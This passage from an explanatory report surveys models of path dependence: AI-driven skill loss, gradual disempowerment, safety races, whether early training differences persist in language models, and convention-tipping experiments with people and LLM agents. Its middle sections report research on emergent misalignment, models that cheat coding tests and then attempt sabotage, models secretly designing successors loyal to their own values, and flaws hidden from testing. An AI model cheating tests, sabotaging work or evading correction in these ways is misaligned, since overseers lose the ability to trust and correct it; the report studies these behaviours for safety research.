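People also need to be able to handle problems that nobody has solved for them before. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, writes z for this capacity and s for the amount of exploring people do, such as diagnosing problems and testing alternatives:

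dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Exploring builds capacity with strength η, and capacity fades at a rate ρ to the extent that people don't explore. The exponent γ is above 1, so exploring builds little when little capacity already exists, as in a firm that has lost its experienced mentors. AI that supplies finished answers lowers s, but AI that suggests competing hypotheses could raise it, which would reverse the results below.

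In Battu's example, η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2, and s falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 at full use. The resting states are then:

| AI use, from 0 to 1 | Skilled state | Threshold below which capacity collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Above 0.583 | None | None: every start leads to 0 |

When AI use reaches 0.583, the skilled state and the threshold meet and disappear, as two resting points of the cubic do when h reaches 0.385. Below that level, more AI use lowers capacity gradually. An equally small increase that crosses it eventually eliminates all remaining capacity.

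The damage may go unnoticed while work stays the same, but it matters when a familiar routine becomes obsolete and people have to find another. In Battu's model, people leave the old routine at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−c/z), where c reflects how hard the change is and z is their capacity. If c = 5, halving capacity from 1 to 0.5 makes a switch about 150 times rarer.

Reducing AI use afterwards makes the skilled state possible again, but people return to it only if their capacity is still above the threshold. If they stop using AI, that threshold is only 0.05, so they recover unless they have lost nearly all their capacity. If they cut use only to 0.5, they need a capacity above 0.29. The strength of the hysteresis therefore depends on how far they cut back.

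The exponent γ matters even more. With γ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the model has one attractor at every level of AI use, and even full use leaves a capacity of 0.25. Battu chose γ above 1 for a plausible reason but didn't estimate it from data.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument of this kind in 2025, without equations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their argument that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Companies would need fewer human workers and managers, AI would produce a growing share of culture, and governments that run on AI would depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and consider it effectively irreversible. Each step resembles the student's decision, because the AI does the job better today and the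 loss of influence comes later.

Jedlička objects that the argument assumes uninterrupted progress in AI and includes only feedback that makes the loss worse. People who feel threatened often organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they fought for limits on AI in 2023. People also act on what they expect, so serious conflict could start long before AI can replace them. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions are very different, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss.

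These objections make a smooth, worldwide slide less likely, but they don't show that resistance would work. If resistance grows stronger as people lose influence, the slide could stop at a new attractor where they keep some influence. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, and Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. If people's power to resist shrinks along with their influence, early resistance could succeed where the same effort a decade later would fail. Neither argument includes measurements that would show whether resistance is more likely to strengthen or weaken as people lose influence.

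### Safety races

In a safety race, developers who spend time and money on safety may fall behind those who don't. Many models of such races use replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology under which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. This can happen without anyone planning ahead, as long as people copy whatever currently earns more.

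Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, use this rule to study whether press coverage could make safety pay without any government regulation. Developers make either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, follow free reviews that are no better than a coin toss, or pay for good reviews that are right with probability q. Working through the payoffs shows that safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only if

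share of users who pay for good reviews > cost of safety / [(2q − 1) × developer's gain from an adoption]

Suppose a developer gains 1 from each adoption and safety costs 0.16. A user gains 1 from a safe product and loses 2 from an unsafe one. Reviews cost the user 0.05 and are right 90 percent of the time. The developer then does better by making a safe product if more than 20 percent of users buy reviews, and a user does better by buying reviews than by refusing AI if more than about 23 percent of products are safe.

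In this example, the outcome depends on what users and developers do at the start. If 40 percent of users initially buy reviews and half the products are safe, both shares rise. If only 10 percent of users buy reviews while the rest refuse AI, and 10 percent of products are safe, both shares fall until every product is unsafe and nobody uses any of them. That state persists because a single safe developer would find no customers, and a single user who bought reviews would find no product worth adopting.

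The good outcome is less stable. Once more than about 92 percent of products are safe, users do better by adopting every product and saving the cost of reviews. Unsafe products then become profitable again, until enough users go back to using reviews. The shares of safe products and of users who rely on reviews therefore keep rising and falling, although safe products are in the majority most of the time.

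If the reviews are right only 55 percent of the time, the required share of paying users rises to 160 percent, which is impossible, so every mixed start leads to the bad outcome. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of limit in their numerical runs, all of which began with an equal mix of strategies. Cooperation between developers and users collapsed when good reviews were too unreliable, or when reviews or safety cost too much.

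The two cases call for different policies. With accurate reviews, a government could pay developers for safety until enough products were safe and enough users bought reviews. The improvement would continue after the payments ended. With poor reviews, the improvement would disappear along with the payments, so the government would have to change the rules permanently. For example, it could impose an expected fine of 0.2 for each unsafe product, which is more than safety costs. Developers would then do better by making safe products whatever users did, and the bad state would no longer be stable. But Correia da Fonseca and colleagues point to earlier models in which excessive regulation keeps people from adopting valuable AI.

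Replicator dynamics describes very large populations, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. If there are five, one company's change of mind moves the share of safe developers by 20 percentage points, enough to cross many boundaries by accident. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' simulations of finite populations, players also sometimes copy others who earn less. A player who compares results with another copies that player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other earns. If safe developers earn 0.2 more, an unsafe one copies a safe one 55 percent of the time, while a safe one copies an unsafe one 45 percent of the time. Near a boundary, an early push therefore makes one outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as in the cubic with random pushes.

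### Bistability as an assumption

These models have two attractors because of their assumptions about how people learn, forget and copy one another. Other reasonable assumptions produce only one, so none of these models shows that the real world has two.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single set of equations can produce many different futures. The equations track people's ability to reason about new problems and their accumulated knowledge, each of which supports the other. Without AI, the model has one attractor. AI can strengthen or weaken four coefficients, and depending on the combination, both quantities rise, both fall, or one rises while the other falls. In one case, both rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle.

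Suppose AI makes reasoning ability fade faster but also helps reasoning produce more knowledge, with each effect measured relative to the original coefficient. If the benefit is smaller than the harm, reasoning ability and knowledge both decline. If the benefit is more than 1.89 times the harm, both improve. Between those two thresholds, only knowledge improves.

The stable state can also disappear, but only under a strong assumption. If AI affects only the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, its maximum effect must be at least 1.23 times that contribution, which means that reasoning would reduce knowledge when the effect is at its maximum. Jolakoski and colleagues varied these effects across a range instead of estimating them, and they know of no multi-year data on people's abilities under sustained AI use that would allow an estimate.

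Huang and Vishnoi propose a way to collect such data. Researchers would record how much each learner delegates, regularly measure skill on tasks done without AI, and use the results to estimate where the boundary lies. There would be better evidence of bistability if learners with the same AI and the same rules started with slightly different habits, on opposite sides of the estimated boundary, and kept growing further apart. A fall in skill among people who use AI would not be enough to show bistability, because it also happens in models with one attractor.

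## Experiments on whether small training differences last in AI models

Researchers can make two AI models that differ in only one respect. They change one thing early in one model's training, train both models identically from then on, and check whether the difference is still there at the end. The results bear on an old disagreement about how precisely developers have to get an AI system's values right.

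### Two predictions about small errors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that developers don't need to get an AI exactly right if it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and helps people correct it. A roughly corrigible AI knows its overseers' preferences only approximately, but it can work out that they would want it to understand those preferences better. So it reports its own flaws, and when it helps design a successor, it aims for one that fits their preferences more closely. A range of nearby starting points therefore leads to the same outcome, and Christiano called this range a basin of attraction.

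Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, was much more pessimistic. He argued that omitting any one of several human values would destroy almost all value, though he didn't claim that every small error would. A mind that shared nearly all human values but not the dislike of repetition might replay a single highly optimised experience forever. A mind that lacked only the value people place on conscious experience might keep making discoveries that nobody enjoys.

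How much value an AI loses by leaving out one of our values depends on how those values combine. Suppose a future is worth √(ab), where a and b are the shares of resources that go to pleasure and to novelty. An even split is best. An AI that gives 60 percent to pleasure and 40 percent to novelty loses only 2 percent of the achievable value, but one that leaves out novelty loses all of it. If the future is worth √a + √b instead, an AI that leaves out novelty loses 29 percent.

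The damage also depends on how much the AI controls. In the first case, if the flawed AI has half of all resources and people spend the other half on novelty, there is no loss. If the AI has 90 percent, the loss is 40 percent. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) includes a similar condition in its definition of fragility, under which slightly different values lead to importantly different places "when subject to extreme optimization".

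The main objection to fragility is that it is a feature of how people describe their values, not of the values themselves. *On the fragility of values* argues that adding a foreign goal to fully specified human values does little harm if that goal can contribute only a small amount to the total, because an AI that maximises the sum never gives up more of the human values than it gains from the other goal. This is correct, but it leaves open whether training produces a complete set of values with something extra or an incomplete set. Yudkowsky's examples are all of incomplete sets.

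Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, raises the main objection to Christiano's prediction. Gillen compares AI developers to engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can quickly fix every leak they see, but after that, more tests on the lake don't help because the remaining weaknesses appear only at sea. The storm stands for a long period in which an AI system does research, improves itself and thinks hard about its own aims.

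Suppose a new system has 100 flaws, 90 of which show up in tests, and each round of work removes half of the visible ones. After ten rounds almost none of the 90 are left, but the other ten remain, so the process settles on a system that still has flaws. Gillen adds that developers usually fix bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which may remove the cause or may just teach the system to pass the test.

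In the comments, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage where the AI is starting to run into a problem but is still willing to report it. Gillen accepted that this could happen but expects most such changes to be quick, since a mind that notices it doesn't endorse a habit usually notices all at once. Another reader pointed out that people tend to lose religious faith in stages, and Gillen agreed this was a decent analogy.

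Max Harms, who proposes training AI systems only to be corrigible, worries about a different problem, which is that a preschooler can't check an adult's plans even if the adult is willing to accept correction. *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) replies that a corrigible AI would develop fairly naturally into a superintelligence with approximately the right values. Nobody has tested either view. Harms told Wilbin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, neither benchmarks nor training runs.

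Christiano's claim about a basin and Yudkowsky's claim about fragility could both be right, because Christiano's is about whether errors last and Yudkowsky's is about how much harm a lasting error does. The experiments so far address only whether errors last, and only indirectly. They test whether a difference survives further training by people, not whether an AI system would help remove it.

### Adding text about AI to the training data

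Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

A small share of pretraining text discusses AI, and some of it describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the material about AI. For some models, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. For others, the AI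 systems in the documents behave badly. They then gave all the models identical post-training.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The table shows how often models chose the bad option on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. In tests after post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

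| Material about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added in the last 9 percent of pretraining | 6% | 14% |
| Good behaviour added in the last 1 percent | 1% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
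| Bad behaviour added in the last 9 percent | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour added in the last 1 percent | 74% | 43% |

The main result is the 9 percent in the third row, compared with 34 percent for ordinary web text. The models had identical post-training, so the 25-percentage-point gap came from the earlier stage. Memorised answers alone don't explain the gap, because the figures were 7 and 31 percent on the 1,503 questions without matching documents.

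Bad examples had a less consistent effect. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, the model ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 21 percent. When they added them only near the end, the harm lasted, at 42 to 43 percent, even though these models were trained on only about a tenth as many of the synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to remove. They also report that the model given bad examples throughout began to improve during the last part of pretraining, while it was still being trained on them, and they can't explain why.

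If this result holds up, early attempts to influence AI could have the opposite of their intended effect. An early push in the wrong direction led to a better outcome than no push, while a smaller, later push in the same direction led to a worse one. Someone who knew only that early training data matters would have wrongly expected the early push to make the outcome worse.

Random guessing would pick the bad option half the time, so the 45 percent in the first row is close to the score of a model with no tendency either way. The ordinary-text model is also an unusually weak baseline after post-training. On the same test, with the same prompt, a publicly available model of similar size, OLMo 2, scored about 8 percent without any of these documents, so other differences in training can matter as much as this one. Because each model cost about $35,000 to train, Tice and colleagues trained only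 one per condition and can't say how much the figures would vary if they repeated the whole process.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found much less persistence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that link good outcomes with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage had disappeared. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the gains as surviving ordinary fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

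The amount of text may explain the different results. The compassion documents totaled about 5 million tokens, while even the smallest set that Tice and colleagues used had about 500 million. No experiment has varied both the amount of early text and the amount of later training, which would be necessary to estimate how quickly the effect of the early text fades.

### Changing only the random seed

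A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. In pretraining, it determines the model's starting weights (its parameters before training) and usually the order in which the model reads the text. Changing the seed is about as small an early difference as possible, because the seed carries no information about what the model should do.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If one model assigns p(s) to token s and another assigns q(s), a standard measure of the difference between them is

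KL = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

This is zero when the two models agree completely. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and many passages, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16 of training, all the models consider every token almost equally likely, so they agree.
- Until about step 256, they learn how common each word is and become more alike.
- Until about step 2,000, they learn to use context, each in a somewhat different way, and move apart sharply.
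- After that they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

The models got steadily better at predicting text throughout training, even while they were becoming less alike. So for a time, models could predict text equally well in several different ways, and the random seed determined which one each model used.

The smallest models finished training about as far apart as they began. Even some larger models ended up less alike on rare words than at the start, though they agreed closely on common words and on words such as "the" and "of". An average can therefore show convergence while models still differ in unusual situations, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. The trend with size suggests that seeds matter less in the much larger models that companies now sell, but this is an extrapolation, since 410 million parameters is very small by current standards.

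Seeds also matter in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, with three seeds each, and then swapped the two models' fine-tuning data. The size of a bias varied moderately with the seed, and a few biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. But the overall pattern of biases depended mostly on the pretrained model. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data.

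The seed seems to matter more for safety tests, at least in small models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measures harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmless general questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

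Not all of that gap comes from the seed. The models' answers in this test were apparently partly random, and with 440 requests, chance alone could spread five scores over nearly 0.05. The gap is also the widest of many that Fraser and colleagues measured. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed. When the models trained on their own answers to the same questions instead of answers written by people, harmfulness rose much less or even fell for a while. In this experiment, then, whether safety got worse depended on the content of the data, and the seed affected only the size of the change.

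### When networks forget their starting point

Whether the starting weights matter depends on the training procedure. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes, the largest 25 times as large as the smallest. With a basic training method and small steps, all the networks classified at least 99.5 percent of the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 percent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap.

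Under the same conditions, three widely used methods that adjust the size of each step automatically nearly removed the gap, reducing it to 4 to 5 points. A well-tuned version of the basic method, with larger steps and several other standard additions, had no gap and was 94.2 percent accurate.

Das and colleagues explain this with clocks that measure how far forgetting has progressed. For the basic method, the clock is

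(1/b) × Σ η²

where b is the number of images per step, η is the step size, and the sum runs over all steps. Steps that are ten times larger make this clock run 100 times faster, while going from 300 passes to 5,000 advances it only about 17 times as far. That helps to explain why patience didn't work. A separate clock, λ × Σ η, applies when the method also shrinks all weights a little at each step, with strength λ. With moderate values for both, it reaches between 5 and 6 by the end of training. If shrinking were the only force, less than 1 percent of an initial difference in size would be left. In the actual experiment, this combination cut the gap to 0.3 points.

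In the terms used for the cubic equation, the starting weights are the initial condition and the training method is part of the rule. The same starting difference can last indefinitely under one rule and disappear under another, and elapsed time is a poor guide to which will happen. Developers generally choose methods that give good results on new data, and in this study those methods also erased the effect of the starting weights. The study covers only small image classifiers, and nobody has shown that the same timescales apply to large language models.

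### Emergent misalignment

The experiments with synthetic documents added millions of texts about AI, but much narrower training can also change a model's behaviour widely. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned them to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile replies to messages that had nothing to do with code, including a user's remark about being bored. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, even though the code was the same.

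The evidence is mixed on whether this is a system crossing into a different basin, though it looks like one. Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weights changed suddenly at one point during fine-tuning, with a matching change in behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a smoother relationship. In most of its runs, each halving of the training error on the narrow data added about the same amount of misalignment. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a change that is gradual relative to training error can look abrupt over time if the error drops quickly.

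Zhang and colleagues also looked for a second stable outcome, in which a model learns the narrow data equally well but stays well behaved otherwise. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the step size, since this might lead the model to a different outcome. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the data better and was also less misaligned. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they asked more test questions. Either all the runs reached the same stable outcome, or they reached different ones that were all misaligned.

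The content of the data mattered more. Zhang and colleagues made two training sets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most popular answers and the other with the least popular. Training on either set caused some broad misalignment, but the unpopular answers caused more. Pretraining also had some lasting effect. On the larger question sets, the average correlation between a fine-tuned model's scores and those of the original pretrained model was about 0.3, so pretraining accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation between questions.

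In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a more realistic case. During training on programming tasks, their models learned to cheat, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The models then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. When the researchers reworded the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. The computer security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment had the same effect. In both cases, a sentence or two of context affected how much the models misbehaved elsewhere, even though the training rewarded the same behaviour.

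Of all the results here, this comes closest to a small early difference with a large effect, and developers can use it deliberately. Correcting the behaviour afterwards seems to work less well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, citing the Anthropic work, report that later fine-tuning fixed the behaviour in chat-like situations but not in others. Tice and colleagues report that adding documents with good examples to pretraining also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment.

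Harmless training data can also make models misbehave. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples in which a behaviour was appropriate, such as choosing farm animals by sex. They then tested the models on questions where it wasn't, such as fairness between men and women at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 1–3 percent to 29–51 percent. The change hardly showed up in broad safety tests. Mixing in general safety examples didn't reliably prevent it, but examples about the affected topic did. Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict how a model will behave by inspecting its training data. Developers may therefore not know in advance what effect the content of that data will have, even where the effect lasts.

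### Why one model says little about a civilisation

In several of these experiments, the content and framing of training data left differences that survived later training. Differences due to the random seed were usually smaller and probably shrink as models grow. This helps anyone who wants to influence AI deliberately, because people can choose data and wording for a purpose but can't predict a seed's effect before training and testing the model.

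But the experiments don't cover what happens after training. In each of them, researchers made one change, followed a fixed procedure and measured the result, usually within weeks. Companies can change their procedure when a model behaves badly, and can retrain the model, go back to an earlier version or replace it. A difference that lasts through one round of post-training may not last once a developer notices it and wants to remove it. Developers wouldn't notice Gillen's hidden flaws, however, so they wouldn't try to remove them.

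A gap between models could also pass to their successors, which may learn from text that the earlier models wrote or that people wrote about them. If half of a gap of 25 percentage points survives each time, less than one point is left after five generations, but if all of it survives, the gap is permanent. Tice and colleagues found that text about how AI systems behave affected how their models behaved, so some inheritance is plausible. No one has measured the fraction that survives, which determines whether different starting points lead to the same long-run outcome or to different ones.

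To test whether Christiano's basin exists, researchers could make models that differ slightly in how readily they accept correction, let each help train its successor, and measure what fraction of the difference remains after several generations. If the difference shrank only on the tests the developers were using, that would support Gillen's view.

Small differences may matter more in the world than in the laboratory because researchers can train five models and average out the effect of the random seed, while a company usually releases one model, with the same quirks for all its users. If the model's behaviour in some rare situation depended on the seed, that one seed would determine it for everyone. The damage would then depend on whether other companies' models, courts, voters or the developers themselves could limit it. None of the experiments includes any of these, and a permanent flaw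 in one model could be harmless if people notice it in time.

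## Experiments with groups of people and groups of AI agents

In a group, each member reacts to what the others have done, so an early accident can spread. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a different accident would have changed the result, so researchers use a many-worlds design. They set up several copies of a group with the same rules and starting state, let each run separately, and compare how they end. If the copies end alike, payoffs or shared preferences probably determined the outcome. If they end differently, chance determined it, and the group's reactions made the chance differences grow or last.

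### Songs and political opinions

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly divided this second group among eight worlds, each with its own download counts, which all started at zero.

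In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who chose independently. The worlds also differed in which songs became hits, more than independent groups would by chance. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

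*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to politics. In two experiments with ten worlds each, 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds in each experiment, participants could see which party had agreed more with each statement so far.

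In the first experiment, this information more than doubled the average gap between the parties. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Across pairs of the eight worlds, the parties swapped sides 49 percent of the time, about as often as they would by coin toss. Social influence therefore reliably produced a partisan divide, but chance largely determined which party took which side.

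The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The party gap among them correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without influence was a weaker guide, and Macy and colleagues give its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Early movers mattered less in the second experiment, in which people thought more about the issue itself. Participants first had to explain their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. The correlation was then 0.42 for the first ten people and 0.69 for the worlds without influence.

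It is less clear how long such differences last. According to Macy and colleagues, a later reanalysis of the song data by van de Rijt found that the eight worlds were slowly converging on the independent listeners' choices. Macy and colleagues found no convergence in their own worlds, but they had chosen a display that made it unlikely, since participants saw only which party was ahead and not by how much.

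Two simple rules show why the display matters. In the first, newcomers see exact counts, and each picks option A with probability (1 − w)a + wS, where a is the share who would pick A on their own, S is the share who have picked it so far, and w is the weight people give to others' choices. After n people, the average distance between S and a is proportional to 1/n^(1 − w). A hundred times as many people cut that distance to a tenth if w is 0.5, but only to 63 percent if w is 0.9. The only attractor is S = a, but two worlds can stay different for so long that the difference looks permanent.

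Now suppose newcomers see only which option is ahead, and follow it with a probability of 60 percent. Once one option leads by ten people, the chance that its lead ever disappears is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7 percent. This rule has two attractors, and the choices of the first few people usually determine which one the group reaches. So a detail as minor as whether a website shows a number or a colour can determine whether an early accident fades or lasts.

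### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group has settled on a convention, changing it takes more than a few early choices. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each pair a face, and both players typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name.

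In five groups, this committed minority made up at most 21 percent of the group. All five groups kept the old name, and on average 6 percent of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25 and 31 percent, and 72 to 100 percent of the other players switched. In one matched pair of groups, the minority failed in one group and succeeded in the other, where it had one more member.

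A simplified version of Centola and colleagues' model shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose that players remember their last 12 rounds, use the name they met more often, and toss a coin if there is a tie. Let C be the committed share of the group and x the share of all choices that use the new name. The group can come to rest only where

x = C + (1 − C) f(x)

and f(x) is the probability that a player who meets the new name with probability x will then choose it. At C = 0.21, there is a stable state in which the uncommitted players use the new name only about 2 percent of the time. As C rises, this state and the basin boundary move towards each other. They meet and disappear at C = 0.242, as in the cubic, and every start then leads to the new name. The full model gives 24.3 percent for large groups.

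The threshold depends on how much the players remember and on the payoffs. With a memory of five rounds instead of 12, it falls to about 16.5 percent. If matching on the new name paid twice as much as matching on the old one, and mismatches paid nothing, the threshold would be about 10 percent. If the old name paid twice as much, it would be about 43 percent. A few committed companies could therefore spread a safety practice much more easily if it saves money than if it costs money. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be a universal value.

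A minority that fails during a short experiment might still succeed later. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated networks in which committed agents move around while everyone else copies the majority they have seen nearby. In many settings, the new convention eventually took over completely, and the size of the minority mainly affected how long this took. But the simulation favors the new convention, because no agents are equally committed to the old one. The old convention can't return once everyone has dropped it, whereas the committed agents keep using the new one even when it fails to spread.

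### Conventions among AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in 2025 that groups of AI agents playing the same naming game also settle on a shared name, and that a committed minority can overturn it. The minority had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group, depending on the model, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026).

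The threshold also depends on which name is in place and which one challenges it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) estimated it for every pair of words in several sets. They used four open models, along with equations for very large groups that they had checked against simulations. In one case, a minority of 3 percent could move a group from one emotion word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. For another pair, the figures were 21 and 29 percent. One convention collapsed without any committed agents, and no minority could bring it back. Agents earned the same points for matching on any word, so these differences came from the models' own biases.

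A minority too small to change a group's word directly can sometimes do it by way of a third word. In one example, a minority of 14 percent first promoted an intermediate word and then switched to its real target. Reaching the target directly would have taken 17 percent. If the minority switched too early, the group stayed with the old word, and if it switched too late, the group settled on the intermediate one. Flint and colleagues found a workable time to switch in fewer than one in five transitions. Someone trying to steer a group this way would need to know both the thresholds and when to switch, and a mistake could establish a convention that nobody wanted.

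Passaro and colleagues used a different method to run many more copies. They took records of how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible five-round history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to 100,000 agents. They repeated most settings 1,000 times. Every run reached agreement for 42 combinations of model and word pair. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs, whatever the group's size and network.

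Chance therefore rarely decided which word won, even though an established word could resist a challenge. The cubic with h = 0.05 is similar, since a level start normally leads to the upper attractor. Finding two stable outcomes doesn't show that they were equally likely to emerge.

To find the thresholds, Passaro and colleagues started groups of 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and looked for the smallest committed minority that changed the group's word in at least half of 200 runs. The medians below are for groups in which any agent could meet any other, and exclude words that collapsed without a challenge.

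| Model | Minority needed to overturn the word the group prefers | Minority needed to overturn the other word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median threshold was 3 percent when the committed agents had the most connections, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest. So even with an exact count of the committed agents, it is hard to tell how close a group is to tipping.

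The two exceptions among the 42 combinations also depended on the network. With GPT-4o, "she" beat "he" in at least 95 percent of runs when anyone could meet anyone. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Random variation would have mattered less in larger groups, so this reversal came from the rule about who meets whom. An early decision about how AI agents connect to one another could matter more than which convention they happen to try first.

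### Cooperation across generations of agents

Cooperation is harder to achieve than agreement in the naming game, where everyone wants to agree. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies cooperation with the donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. Donors can see how generous the recipient was in the previous round. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does best by keeping its own units while others give.

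After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per model. On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting improvement, and cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined in all five runs.

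Cooperation developed in three of the five Claude runs, where the first generation gave away averages of 50, 53 and 54 percent of its units. It failed to develop in the other two, where the first generation gave away 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may be unable to build cooperation if its initial generosity is below some threshold.

There appears to be a basin boundary between 47 and 50 percent initial generosity, but the evidence is weak. Even if initial generosity had no effect, the two runs that failed would be the two with the least generous starts one time in ten by chance. A better test would assign the first generation's generosity at random, with many runs on each side of the supposed boundary. All five GPT-4o runs declined, which suggests that random variation between starts had little effect on the outcome for that model.

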